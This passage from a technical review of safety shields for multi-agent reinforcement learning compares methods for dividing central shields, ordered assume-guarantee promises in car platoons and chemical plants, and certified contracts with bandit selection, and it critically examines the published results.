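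A shield with one step of memory can let the agents move freely for one step after the light goes out, while a shield without memory has to restrict their moves immediately. If the light reveals nobody within five cells, the other agent is at least six cells away. One step later it is at least four cells away, so every move is still safe. After another step the distance may be only two, and the agents could both enter the cell between them.

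The next table gives the average discounted reward with random starting positions. "Memory" is the number of past observations that the shield uses in addition to the current one. The last column gives violations per 100 test episodes without a shield.

| Grid | Recharge steps | No memory | Memory of 1 | Memory of 2 | Central shield | No shield | Violations without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
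| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 × 6 | 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| 6 × 6 | 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | not tried | 16.9 | 43.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | not tried | 14.5 | 18.3 | 9.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | not tried | 38.9 | 49.8 | 6.4 |

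No shielded agent broke the safety rule. Unshielded agents broke it hundreds of thousands of times during training across the tasks in the paper. Only the SAT method found separate shields for Flashlight.

Melcer and colleagues conclude that agents with their shields perform about as well as the others, or better. The results support this for the older tasks but not for the small Flashlight grid, where agents with separate shields always earned less than those with a central one, and the gap grew with the recharge time. On the large grid, agents with one step of memory did better than those with a central shield when the light recharged in two or three steps. However, the averages come from only ten runs, and the standard errors for the central shield were about 14 and 17. With a recharge time of four steps, agents with separate shields did far worse than those with no shield, a result that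 appears only in the appendix.

An agent that loses one point at every step until the episode ends scores about −49. Agents without memory that started from fixed positions on the large grid scored exactly −49.0 in every run at the two shorter recharge times, so they evidently never reached their goals. The scores far below −49 suggest that some agents also kept hitting walls, which carries a ten-point penalty each time.

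The solver accepts any shield that satisfies the constraints, regardless of how useful it is to the learners. This may be one reason the results differ between the two versions of the work. For the small grid with three recharge steps and no memory, the short paper reports an average of −0.6, while the full paper reports 65.4. For future work, Melcer and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of shields or improving them during training.

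For the mazes, the main text reports only results from ISR with random starts. Separate shields scored 61.1 or 45.0 there, depending on how the algorithm chose the rectangles, compared with 61.8 for a central shield and 5.6 with no shield. But in the MIT and SUNY mazes with random starts, every method averaged between −42 and −49. The learners mostly failed to solve these two mazes even without a shield, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the shields reduce performance.

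### What a longer memory costs

The algorithm adds memory by replacing each observation with a short sequence of observations, leaving the rest of the encoding unchanged. One extra observation was enough for the particles with momentum, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length.

| Flashlight grid | Memory | SAT variables | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0 | 15,106 | under 0.1 seconds |
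| 6 × 6 | 1 | 602,990 | 3 seconds |
| 6 × 6 | 2 | 25,841,806 | 273 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 127,296 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 5,763,840 | 53 seconds |

Each additional observation multiplied the number of variables by 40 to 45. At that rate, a memory of three on the small grid would need more than a billion variables. Limiting memory also keeps each search finite. Failing to find a shield with a memory of two does not rule out one with a memory of three, and the undecidability results mean that no general method can calculate how much memory would be enough.

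### A language for agreed sequences

Yang and Yoshida let the designer specify part of the solution. In their process language, a shield is a short program made from the following elements:

- "Sh.P" means that the next state must lie in the set Sh, after which P applies.
- "P₁ ∥g P₂" means that P₁ applies if the current state lies in the set g, and P₂ applies otherwise.
- "μX.P" means that P applies and starts again wherever X appears in it.
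- "idle" ends the process successfully, and "fail" ends it unsuccessfully.

For example, "μX.Safe.X" means "always move to a safe state". A compiler turns the program into an automaton that reads states, and then into a global machine. This machine tracks the current position in the program and the set of states the environment might be in. At each step, it finds the joint actions that lead from every one of those states into the required next set, and outputs a largest rectangle of them.

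Each agent then receives a local machine that reads only that agent's observations. Its state is the set of global-machine states that fit what the agent has seen. The local machine permits an action only if it is on the agent's list in every global state in the set. Since the global machine already uses sets of environment states, the local machines use sets of sets, so the size of a local machine can be doubly exponential in the number of environment states.

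### Two blind agents, move by move

The main example has two agents, A1 and A2, whose observations never change. A1 must move two cells down, and A2 two cells to the right. One arrangement that fits the published moves is a 3 × 3 grid with A1 in the top middle cell and A2 in the left middle cell. Both routes then pass through the centre, where the agents collide if they set off at the same time. The designer's program lists the safe states in order, and each compiled local machine permits exactly one action at every step.

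| Step | A1 | A2 | Result in this arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | stay | A1 is in the centre, A2 is still on the left |
| 2 | down | right | A1 reaches its target, A2 enters the centre |
| 3 | stay | right | A2 reaches its target |
| 4 onwards | stay | stay | both remain at their targets |

Yang and Yoshida checked the result with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in such models, and found zero probability of a collision or a shield failure.

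They argue that a shield based only on local observations is impossible in this example, and that automaton-based constructions are ineffective because no agent has an action that is guaranteed to be safe whatever the others do. Both claims are too strong. If both agents always stay where they are, they never collide, and they need no observations or memory to do this. Staying is not always individually safe, because the other agent might move into the same cell, but {stay} × {stay} is a safe rectangle of joint actions. However, agents restricted to it never reach their targets.

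The new method also uses automata, since each local machine is an automaton with five states that count the steps. The improvement comes from combining this memory with an agreed sequence of moves. At step 2, the counter alone cannot rule out that both agents stayed where they were at step 1, in which case "down" and "right" would now lead to a collision. The agreed sequence rules this out because it required A1 to go down at step 1.

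This differs from the method of Melcer and colleagues, whose memory holds past observations and accounts for every move the environment permits. A blind agent's observations contain no information about anyone's moves, so that method would not permit this crossing, however long the memory. It could if each agent also remembered its own actions, an option they mention but consider unnecessary in most cases.

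The agreed sequence can also be unsafe for the blind agents if a motor stalls. If A1's motor stalls at step 1, A1 stays in the top cell, and at step 2 A1 moves down into the centre while A2 moves right into it. Neither agent notices the stall, because their observations are the same as before. From step 2 onwards, each local machine includes "fail" among its possible states, but "fail" permits every action, so it doesn't affect the list of permitted actions as long as the plan might still be on course. The zero probability from PRISM applies only to a model in which motors do not stall.

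### A cautious shield and a permissive one

Yang and Yoshida also tested two general-purpose shields on small grids where two or three agents had to reach their targets without entering the same cell. The agents saw their surroundings within a given radius and the rough direction of their targets, and chose at random among their permitted actions. The cautious shield uses the program "always move to a safe state". It treats all safe states as possible at every step and permits only joint actions that are safe in all of them, so the agents often all stay where they are. The permissive shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations.

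Without a shield, the agents collided in 72.7 per cent of runs with two agents on the 4 × 4 grid, 96.9 per cent with three agents on the same grid and 98.6 per cent with three agents on the 3 × 3 grid. Neither shield allowed any collisions. The cautious shield never failed. The table shows how often the permissive shield failed and the share of runs in which all agents reached their targets.

| Grid | Agents | Radius | Reached, cautious | Reached, permissive | Failed, permissive |
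|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.295 | 0.325 |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.906 | 0 |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.929 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.292 | 0.363 |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.256 | 0.414 |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.533 | 0.022 |

The radius makes almost no difference to the cautious shield, as expected, because that shield does not distinguish between observations. For two agents on the 4 × 4 grid, the cautious shield reduces the success rate from 27.3 per cent without a shield to about 5 per cent. The permissive shield performs much better with a larger radius. For two agents, increasing the radius from zero to one eliminates its failures and triples its success rate. Three agents need a radius of two for a similar reduction in failures. The grids are crowded (the 4 × 4 grid has nine obstacles and only seven free cells), so failures might be less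 common in more open spaces.

A separate experiment combined the shields with Q-learning. With the permissive shield, agents reached their targets most often and never collided, whether the shield was present during training or added afterwards. With the cautious shield, trained agents did only slightly better than random ones. The experiment used two agents on a 3 × 3 grid with a radius of one, where the shields never failed, so it doesn't show how agents learn when their shields sometimes fail.

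### When the shield has nothing to offer

Yang and Yoshida attribute the permissive shield's failures to limited observation, but the cautious shield had the same observations and never failed. In this task, agents in different cells are always safe if they all stay, so a safe joint action existed every time the permissive shield failed. The likely cause is that the method picks a largest rectangle for each combination of observations separately, without checking whether an agent's lists have an action in common. The SAT encoding avoids this weakness, and Yang and Yoshida propose adding such an encoding in future work.

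An even simpler remedy for this task is to start every rectangle from the joint action in which all agents stay, and then enlarge it as in the 2022 division algorithm. Every list then contains "stay", so an agent that cannot tell several states apart still has at least that action available in all of them.

It is less clear what an agent should do if its list is empty during a run. Yang and Yoshida record the failure but give no rule for the agent's next action. The zero collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the agents would stay safe afterwards, particularly if the simulation ends a run when a shield fails. Stopping is a natural choice, but it is safe only if the other agents' lists allow for it. An agent whose own shield still works may be about to enter the stopped agent's cell, relying on that agent to leave.

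Every agent's shield therefore has to include a safe response to failure from the start. The designer can require all lists to remain safe if any agent stops, but this blocks moves such as following close behind another agent. The algorithm by Melcer and colleagues instead produces no shield if any observation would leave an agent with an empty list. The designer then learns of the failure before any agent moves, and can add sensors, memory or communication. In tasks like Flashlight, where stopping is itself a violation, checking in advance is safer because an agent with an empty list has no fallback.

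## Promises made in a fixed order among cars in a platoon

Brorholt and colleagues (2024) compute a small shield for each agent directly, rather than computing a central shield and dividing it. They build each shield from a model that contains only what that agent observes. Each shield has to guarantee safety whatever the other agents do, which is often impossible, so the designer lets some agents rely on promises made by others.

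The main example is a platoon of n cars in a single lane, numbered from back to front. The front car, car n, accelerates and brakes at random, and a learning agent drives each of the others. Once a second, an agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes the car's speed by −2, 0 or 2 metres per second. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second, so the cars can also reverse. The safety rule is that every gap dᵢ, between car i and car i + 1, stays above 0 and below 200 metres. If a gap closes, both cars are damaged, stop and no longer respond to their agents.

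### What one car observes

Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. With three cars, the full state is (v₁, v₂, v₃, d₁, d₂), and car 1 observes only (v₁, v₂, d₁). This reduction is called a projection. The projected model for car 1 treats the rest of the platoon as part of the environment. It includes a step from one observation to another if any full state that fits the first can lead to any full state that fits the second, whatever the other agents do.

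A local shield is the solution of the usual safety game on this small model. The designer first splits the global rule into one rule φᵢ per agent, such as "0 < dᵢ < 200" for car i. An observation counts as safe only if every full state that fits it satisfies φᵢ. Brorholt and colleagues then prove the following theorem:

If the rules φᵢ together imply the global rule, and every agent has a local shield that enforces its own φᵢ in its projected model, then the local shields together enforce the global rule.

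The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the platoon broke φᵢ although every car followed its shield. Car i's observations would then form a run of its projected model that includes an unsafe observation, which car i's shield rules out. The theorem requires that the environment always accept at least one combination of the permitted actions, a weaker version of the condition in Melcer and colleagues' division theorem. Since each shield restricts only its own agent's actions, the permitted joint actions form a rectangle and the agents don't need to communicate.

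How the designer splits the rule affects how much freedom the agents keep. In Game 1, giving both agents the whole rule permits only (0,0). If the designer instead gives agent 2 the rule "choose 0" and agent 1 no rule, the theorem still applies, and the agents are permitted the larger rectangle {0,1} × {0}.

### The car that cannot avoid being hit

In the platoon, the obvious split works only for the rearmost car, car 1. It can avoid hitting car 2 whatever car 2 does, because both have the same brakes and car 1 can keep far enough back. Car 2 could avoid hitting car 3 in the same way, but it cannot stop car 1 from hitting it from behind.

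Suppose car 1 hits car 2, which stops 25 metres behind car 3 and can neither follow it nor get out of its way. Car 3 is travelling at 10 metres per second. If it keeps that speed, the gap reaches 200 metres after 17.5 seconds. If it brakes and then reverses, it hits car 2 after 12.5 seconds.

Car 2 does not observe car 1, so its projected model allows a hit from behind at any time. Every state in that model is therefore a dead end, and the elimination removes all of them. Brorholt and colleagues point out that observing the gap behind it would not help car 2 either, because it cannot avoid a collision if car 1 approaches at full speed while car 3 stands still.

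### Promises from back to front

Human drivers solve this problem by assuming that the driver behind them will keep a safe distance. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for proving systems with several components correct, makes such assumptions precise. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as A holds. In the standard proof rule, the first component guarantees G₁ with no assumptions, the second guarantees G₂ assuming G₁, and so on, until the last guarantees the global rule.

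That rule normally applies to finished programs. Here the agents have yet to learn their policies, so the shields have to enforce the guarantees whatever the agents learn. If T is the whole system, the version by Brorholt and colleagues is:

- **Premise, for every agent i:** shield i enforces φᵢ in agent i's projection of T[φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁].
- **Conclusion:** all the shields together enforce φ₁, …, φₙ in T.

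T[φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁] is the system after removing the joint actions that would endanger an earlier promise, which leaves exactly the actions that the most permissive central shield for those promises would allow. Computing that central shield is unnecessary in the platoon, because deleting the transitions in which the car behind hits car i is enough. Car 2's model is then the same as car 1's, so the same local shield can be computed once and used for every car.

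The proof goes through the agents in order. Shield 1 relies on no other agent's promise, so φ₁ holds in the whole system. The most permissive shield for φ₁ allows everything that shield 1 allows, so every run possible under shield 1 was already in the model used to compute shield 2. Shield 2 therefore enforces φ₂ as well. The same argument applies to each later agent, using only promises already proved. If agent 1 also relied on agent 2, the proof could not establish either promise first.

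### Three cars, with numbers

Adalat and colleagues, who reuse the platoon in their own experiments, compute the new gap from the average difference in speed over the step. With the cars numbered from back to front and steps of one second, their formula is

dᵢ′ = dᵢ + ½[(vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ) + (vᵢ₊₁′ − vᵢ′)]

where the primes mark values after the step. The worst case for a follower is that the car in front brakes until it is reversing at 10 metres per second. If the follower is faster and brakes all the way too, the gap shrinks by

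(vᵢ − vᵢ₊₁)(vᵢ + vᵢ₊₁ + 20) / 4 metres,

so the current gap must be larger than that. An action is safe if the gap will still be large enough after the car in front has braked for one step.

Suppose car 1 is travelling at 12 metres per second and cars 2 and 3 at 10. The gaps are 30 metres between cars 1 and 2, and 25 metres between cars 2 and 3.

| Car | Current gap | Braking is safe above | Coasting is safe above | Accelerating is safe above | Permitted now |
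|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 21 m | 43 m | 67 m | brake |
| 2 | 25 m | 0 m | 20 m | 42 m | brake or coast |

If car 1 coasted while car 2 braked, the gap would fall to 27 metres. Car 1 would then be moving at 12 and car 2 at 8, and car 1 would need a gap of more than 40 metres. Car 1 must therefore brake. If both cars brake, the gap is 28 metres and car 1 needs only 19, so it can keep its promise whichever action car 2 chooses. Car 2 relies on that promise and has to consider only its distance from car 3.

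Car 1 doesn't rely on any promise, so its shield must also cover the case where car 2 hits car 3. The figures in the table are large enough only if a damaged car slows down no faster than a braking one.

These distances are conservative. Under the random rule for the front car in Brorholt and colleagues, a front car travelling at 10 metres per second must brake ten times in a row to reach full reverse, which has about a 1 in 187,000 chance of happening.

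### Learning from front to back

The shields also make it possible to train the agents one at a time. One agent depends on another if the second agent's policy can change the probability of what the first observes. Without shields, every car depends on the car behind it, because that car might hit it. The shields prevent such collisions, so each car depends only on the cars in front.

Brorholt and colleagues use this in a method they call cascading learning. The algorithm picks an agent that depends on no untrained agent, trains it, fixes its policy and moves on to the next. In the platoon, the car directly behind the random front car learns first and car 1 learns last, which is the reverse of the order of the promises. While one car learns, the untrained cars choose at random among their permitted actions. This doesn't affect the learner because they are all behind it. If agents depend on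 each other in a cycle, the algorithm stops with an error.

Each agent learns under the conditions it will face once all the others have finished learning, so its environment does not change as they learn.

The policies are also Pareto optimal if the learner finds the best policy for each agent given the policies already fixed, and if that policy is unique. Pareto optimal here means that any change of policies raises the expected cost of at least one agent. If some agents change their policies, the one that learned first depends only on agents whose policies have not changed. Its original policy was the unique best response to theirs, so its expected cost rises.

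This is a weak form of optimality because each car minimises only its own cost. The car behind the leader might save a metre by accelerating and braking abruptly, which could force eight followers to keep larger gaps. That outcome can be Pareto optimal even if the total cost is much higher than necessary.

### Ten cars

Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a central shield for three cars, but gave up after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the work done. With speeds in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres, one car has about 51,000 possible observations, while the three-car platoon has about 162 million states. They then lowered the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50. With this limit, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the original 200-metre limit, the local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they used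 it for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars.

Each agent's objective was to minimize the sum of its distances to the car in front over 100 seconds. The researchers compared cascading learning with a central learner that chose one of 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions for the whole platoon. Both used the same shields and the same learning program, Uppaal Stratego. A third set of agents used MAPPO, a standard multi-agent deep-learning algorithm. These agents had no shield and received a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

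| Method | Shield | Total cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | yes | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Central learner | yes | slightly lower than random | just under 80 m |
| Cascading learning | yes | 26,435 at best | 29 m |
| MAPPO | no | 16,854 at best, often above 100,000 | 19 m at best |

Cascading learning converged quickly to very similar policies in every run, while the central learner did not improve with more training. The two differed only in how they learned, so most of the gain came from training the cars one at a time, and the shield by itself barely helped the central learner.

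The comparison with MAPPO is harder to interpret because MAPPO used a different learning algorithm as well as having no shield, and it ran with default settings. Its best policy had a 36 per cent lower cost than the best from cascading learning, but it drove very close to the car in front and risked a crash. At the end of training, many of MAPPO's test runs still broke the safety rule, while none of the shielded agents' runs did.

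### Ten tanks in a chemical plant

The second case study has more complicated dependencies. Ten production units, each with a storage tank, pass liquid downstream to two consumers. Every half-second, each unit's agent opens or closes each of the unit's three inflows, but it cannot close the outflows. This gives eight combinations per unit (the paper counts nine), or more than a billion for the plant. An agent observes only a shared clock and the volume in its own tank.

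No tank may reach 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Each open pipe carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second. Unit 9's two outflows can drain up to 6.3 litres per second, but only one of its three inflows comes from an outside supplier. If the units upstream are empty, unit 9 may receive as little as 2.15 litres per second, so it has no local shield. It receives at least 6.45 when all three inflows work, which is just enough to cover the outflow.

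Brorholt and colleagues therefore added a promise, not contained in the safety rule, that no unit ever runs empty. Units 1 to 3 make this promise without relying on other units. Units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and the promises continue downstream to units 9 and 10. The units needed only two different shields, one for units with a single outflow and one for units with two, and computing them took less than a second.

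Once no tank can run empty, a unit's volume depends only on what flows out of it downstream, so learning starts with unit 10 and moves upstream. The agents pay for liquid from outside suppliers but get it free from other units. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for the central learner and 291 for the best MAPPO agents. The unshielded agents gained nothing from taking risks here, and they still broke the safety rule in some test runs.

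### What the designer still has to choose

The theorem can be used to check a set of promises but not to find one. Brorholt and colleagues write that finding promises "is an art", though they consider it reasonably simple in practice. In the platoon, the promises are just the parts of the safety rule, but in the plant someone had to notice that the rule was too weak for units 1 to 8. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that a program could find promises by trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm. This would probably take many trials, since only 22 of the 12,001 sets of promises that Adalat and colleagues considered for a three-car platoon passed their safety check. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, derive contracts automatically from an automaton, but they use them to divide a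 team's task rather than to build safety shields.

The designer must also supply a model of what can happen. *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt* describes a 2026 follow-up in which a shield adapts while the program estimates unknown transition probabilities, but the designer still has to know which transitions are possible. The platoon's model contains nothing behind car 1. On a real road, another vehicle could hit car 1 from behind, and car 1 could no more prevent this than car 2 could without a promise. Car 2 would then lose its guarantee too, because a halted car 1 cannot back away if car 2 reverses.

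Finally, the designer has to order the promises so that each one comes after those it relies on. Traffic in a single lane and liquid flowing downstream both provide a natural order, but not every system does. Suppose an upstream unit in the plant can release up to 6.3 litres per second through its two outflows, and the designer replaces one of its outside suppliers with a recycling pipe from unit 9. The two remaining suppliers guarantee only 4.3 litres per second, so the unit's promise never to run empty now relies on unit 9, whose own promise already relies on the units upstream. The plant may still be safe if every unit keeps its promise, but no suitable order exists, so this proof rule cannot establish that.

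## Promises that depend on one another

Adalat and colleagues (2026) developed a method that doesn't need such an order. They give each agent a promise, call the set of promises a contract, and check all the promises at once. If the contract passes, every agent may rely on the promises of all the others, including those that rely on its own.

### A runner and two doors

Adalat and colleagues introduce the method with a task called Pressure Plate. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* describes the original as a series of connected rooms, each with a closed doorway and a plate that only one assigned agent can activate. That agent must stay on its plate while the others go through. The version Adalat and colleagues use has three agents and two doors on a 7 × 4 grid. Two agents are holders, and door k is open exactly while holder k stands on plate k. The third agent, the runner, must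 pass through both doors to reach the goal.

The safety rule is that the runner must never be cut off on the far side of a door. It uses the following facts, where k is 0 or 1:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | an agent has reached the goal |
| Iₖ | the runner is in doorway k |
| Aₖ | the runner is beyond door k |
| Bₖ | the runner has an open route back to the near side of door k |
| Hₖ | holder k has not abandoned plate k before the goal |

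With G for "always" and ⋀ₖ for "for both doors", the rule is

Φ = G ⋀ₖ ((¬Z ∧ (Iₖ ∨ Aₖ)) → Bₖ)

This means that at every step, if nobody has reached the goal and the runner is in or beyond a door, the runner can still get back. The calculation of Bₖ treats walls and closed doors as obstacles but ignores the other agents, so the runner counts as having a way back even when a teammate is blocking it.

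The contract has one promise per agent:

C = ⟨G H₀, G H₁, Φ⟩

Each of the two holders promises never to leave its plate before the goal is reached, and the runner promises to obey the safety rule Φ. The promises together imply Φ because it is one of them, so only the agents' ability to keep all three needs checking.

### How a promise selects a rectangle

A simplified version has one door, one holder and the runner. The holder is on its plate, and the runner is one step from going through the open door. Each agent can move in four directions or stay, and any move would take the holder off its plate. Four of the 25 joint actions are unsafe because the runner goes through the door while the holder leaves the plate.

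This is the game that forbids (1,1), with more actions. The agents can use either of two largest rectangles:

| Runner may | Holder may | Joint actions | Total length of the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| do anything | only stay | 5 | 6 |
| do anything except cross | do anything | 20 | 9 |

Adalat and colleagues prefer the rectangle with the greatest total list length. If the agents had only the safety rule, that would be the second rectangle, and the runner could never go through the door. The promise "always H" makes the holder's four moves unsafe, because each would break it, so only the first rectangle is left. The promise cuts the permitted joint actions from 20 to 5, but the runner could not finish the task without it.

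### Certifying a contract

To check a contract, Adalat and colleagues first turn each promise φᵢ into a safety automaton. They then run all the automata in parallel with a finite model of the environment. A state of this product has the form

x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ)

where s is the environment's state and qᵢ is the current state of the automaton for agent i's promise. Post(x, a) is the set of all product states that can follow x after joint action a.

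The elimination from the ordinary safety game then runs on the product:

W₀ = all product states

Wₘ₊₁ = the states x in which no automaton is in a bad state, and which have a non-empty rectangle R such that Post(x, a) lies in Wₘ for every joint action a in R

The iteration stops at the largest region W in which the agents always have such a rectangle. For each x in W, the algorithm picks one rectangle R(x) = R¹(x) × … × Rⁿ(x) whose joint actions all lead back into W. Agent i's shield, or mask, is the list Rⁱ(x).

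A contract is certified if its promises together imply the global rule and the initial product state lies in W. The second condition ensures that the agents can keep their promises from the start.

Even a single safe joint action counts as a rectangle, so W contains exactly the states from which a central controller could keep all the promises.

### Why the circle does no harm

If agent 1 keeps its promise provided that agent 2 does, and vice versa, both might still break their promises, so such circular reasoning usually proves nothing. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use two small programs to explain when it is valid. One repeatedly copies variable d into variable c, and the other copies c into d. Both variables start at 0.

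Suppose that each of two programs promises to keep its variable at 0 forever, provided that the other does the same. Both variables then stay at 0, because the first program to change its variable would break its promise while the other was still keeping its own. Now suppose that each promises that its variable will eventually equal 1, provided that the other's does too. If neither program ever changes its variable, neither variable reaches 1, yet each program has kept its conditional promise because the other's variable stayed at 0. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission", because they occur at no particular moment. Contracts avoid this problem by using only promises from the safety fragment of temporal logic, where every violation happens at a definite step.

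Agents that act simultaneously need one more precaution, since two of them could break their promises in the same step. In the game that forbids (1,1), each agent might choose 1, assuming the other will choose 0. The certified lists prevent this because every combination of listed actions is safe. Each agent relies on the others to stay within their lists, but they can choose any action listed.

Adalat and colleagues prove by induction over time steps that the run never leaves W if every agent always chooses from its own list. The run starts in W because the contract is certified. If the state at step t is in W, the joint action belongs to the rectangle for that state, so every possible next state is also in W. No automaton is in a bad state anywhere in W, so all the promises hold, and together they imply the global rule.

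This proof does not depend on the order of the agents. It would also apply to a finite model of the chemical plant with the recycling pipe, as long as the units together can prevent every tank from running empty.

### What each agent has to know

An agent's list depends on the product state x, which includes every agent's position and every automaton's state. To run without communication, each agent must be able to compute its own list from its past observations and the identity of the current contract. Adalat and colleagues call this condition local mask identifiability. The agent does not need to know the other agents' lists.

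A stricter promise can make this easier. If a holder promises to stay on its plate until the goal is reached, its list is the same at every step, whether or not it can see the runner. If it promised to stay only while the runner was beyond the door, it would have more freedom but would need to know where the runner was.

The formulation assumes identifiability, meaning that each agent's observations come with enough extra information to recover its list. The certification algorithm doesn't test this assumption, which could be a substantial one in the warehouse task, where a robot's sensors reach only one cell. Game 3 showed that having a safe joint action in every state is not enough if an agent cannot tell the states apart. On real robots, the extra information would have to come from better sensors, memory or messages. The safety proof does not apply to an agent that computes the wrong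 list.

### Where ordinary per-agent shields fail

Adalat and colleagues compare contracts with factorised shields, which don't rely on teammates. The three tasks that have no such shield for the full safety rule are Pressure Plate and the routing and warehouse tasks mentioned earlier.

In Pressure Plate, a runner beyond a door cannot stop the holder from leaving. For the comparison, the researchers gave the holders no rule and the runner a stricter one:

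G ¬(I₀ ∨ A₀ ∨ I₁ ∨ A₁)

This rule keeps the runner out of both doorways for ever. It is safe, but the runner can never reach the goal.

InstaDeep's *Connector Environment* describes the routing task, Connector, in which each agent has to connect a start position to a target and leaves a path that no agent can cross. Adalat and colleagues use two agents on a 5 × 5 grid and reserve the centre cell for one of them. The rule requires this reserved route to stay clear, but its owner cannot ensure that alone.

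The warehouse task, RWARE, has two robots, and an unloaded one must not block one that is carrying a requested shelf. The robots can only drive forwards and turning takes a whole step, so a blocking robot that faces the wrong way must turn before it can move aside. Klukas and Neary avoid such interference by assuming that every agent can idle without affecting the agents at work. That assumption does not hold in RWARE, where an unloaded robot can violate the constraint by standing still.

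These tasks differ in how much they need circular promises. In Pressure Plate, a holder can keep its promise without help by staying where it is, so the holders could promise first and the runner last, as in the ordered method of Brorholt and colleagues. The same approach can work in Connector if the other agent promises to stay off the reserved cell and the owner relies on that promise. Factorised shields fail in these two tasks because each agent must guarantee the whole rule, including the parts that only a teammate can control.

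In the warehouse, each robot may be the carrier at one time and the blocker at another. Each robot's promise can therefore depend on the other's, so there is no order in which to prove them one at a time. Of the three tasks, this one best shows why the circular proof is useful.

### A comparison with divided central shields

Decentralised shielding may still be possible without added promises, even when there is no factorised shield. In the experiments, the researchers trained Shielded-Joint-PPO, which chooses all agents' actions together under a shield, on all three tasks. A central shield therefore exists for each task, and the algorithm of Melcer and colleagues could divide it wherever the conditions of their theorem hold.

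Contracts do not extend the range of tasks that agents with full information can perform safely. Suppose a central shield exists for the global rule, and every agent promises the whole rule. The promises then imply the rule, and the agents can keep them together because the central shield exists. This contract therefore passes both tests, as long as each agent's promise may refer to all the facts in the rule.

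A divided central shield would thus have been a more demanding baseline than a shield that guards against arbitrary teammates. The researchers did not include one, so their experiments can't show whether contracts earn more reward than the division algorithm. There is good reason to expect that they would in some tasks, since neither the division algorithm nor a size-based choice of rectangle depends on reward.

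This can matter a lot in Level-Based Foraging, another of the six tasks. Two agents stand next to a piece of food that is too heavy for either to load alone, and the safety rule forbids failed attempts to load it. Each agent has six actions, including "load", so there are 36 joint actions. The 26 safe ones are the one in which both agents load and the 25 in which neither does. The largest rectangle contains those 25. The rectangle containing only (load, load) is much smaller, but loading is the only way to earn reward.

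A factorised shield exists here, but it too must forbid loading, because the other agent might not join in. A promise to load whenever both agents are in place would make the smaller rectangle the only choice. Candidate contracts for this task can include a promise about cooperative loading.

### Choosing contracts by reward

Adalat and colleagues search for contracts before training and store the certified ones in a library. During training, a program treats the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler plays several slot machines to find the most profitable one. Each contract is one machine. The program uses a contract for a block of five or ten episodes, records the average return y per agent and episode, and then chooses a contract for the next block.

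It keeps a count N and a total score S for every contract. After each block, it multiplies all counts and scores by 0.95, then adds 1 to the count and y to the score of the contract it has just used. Old results lose weight in this way because the agents are still learning, and a contract that worked badly at first may work well later. Once the program has tried every contract, it selects the one with the highest value of

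S/N + β √(ln(1 + max{1, total of all counts}) / N)

The first term is the recent average return. The second is a bonus for contracts with few recent trials, and β determines its size.

All agents must switch contracts together, and only between episodes. Suppose one contract requires the holder to stay on its plate and another requires the runner to stay in front of the door. If the agents switched to the second contract while the runner was beyond the door, the holder could leave immediately and the runner would be cut off. An episode that starts in a certified state and uses one contract throughout is safe, whichever contract the program chooses. During training, the agents need some communication to agree on the contract and possibly to combine their returns. After training, they don't need to communicate if each can compute its own list.

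The bonus can stop the program from settling on a good contract. Each block reduces the counts by 5 per cent, so their total can never exceed 20. With β = 1 and a total near that limit, a contract with a count of 1 has a bonus of about 1.7, more than an agent can earn in an entire episode of Connector. With dozens of distinct contracts, the program would keep rotating through them.

For Level-Based Foraging, the researchers set β to 0 to avoid repeatedly testing contracts with low reward. However, discounting reduces S and N by the same factor, so an unused contract keeps its old average. If a good contract scores badly in its first block because the agents are still untrained, the program may never return to it. Adalat and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the selection converges to the best contract.

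### What the optimality theorem requires

The researchers also prove that the library can preserve the best safe behaviour. Let π* be a deterministic policy with the highest expected return among all policies that satisfy the safety rule. If some certified contract in the library permits every action π* takes, then the best return available under the library's contracts equals the return of π*.

The proof is short. Every policy that follows a certified contract is safe, so none can earn more reward than π*, and the suitable contract allows the agents to use π*. Ensuring that the library contains such a contract is the difficult part. For example, the theorem would not apply to a Pressure Plate library whose only contract kept the runner out of the doorways.

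A suitable contract exists in principle if the promises can be detailed enough to prescribe the optimal action in every state. The experiments used much simpler promises. The researchers limited candidate formulas to depth 2, where a basic fact has depth 1, and did not use "weak-until" in any of the six tasks. These limits allow promises such as "always p" but not the alarm rule described at the beginning, in which a ban lasts until a reset.

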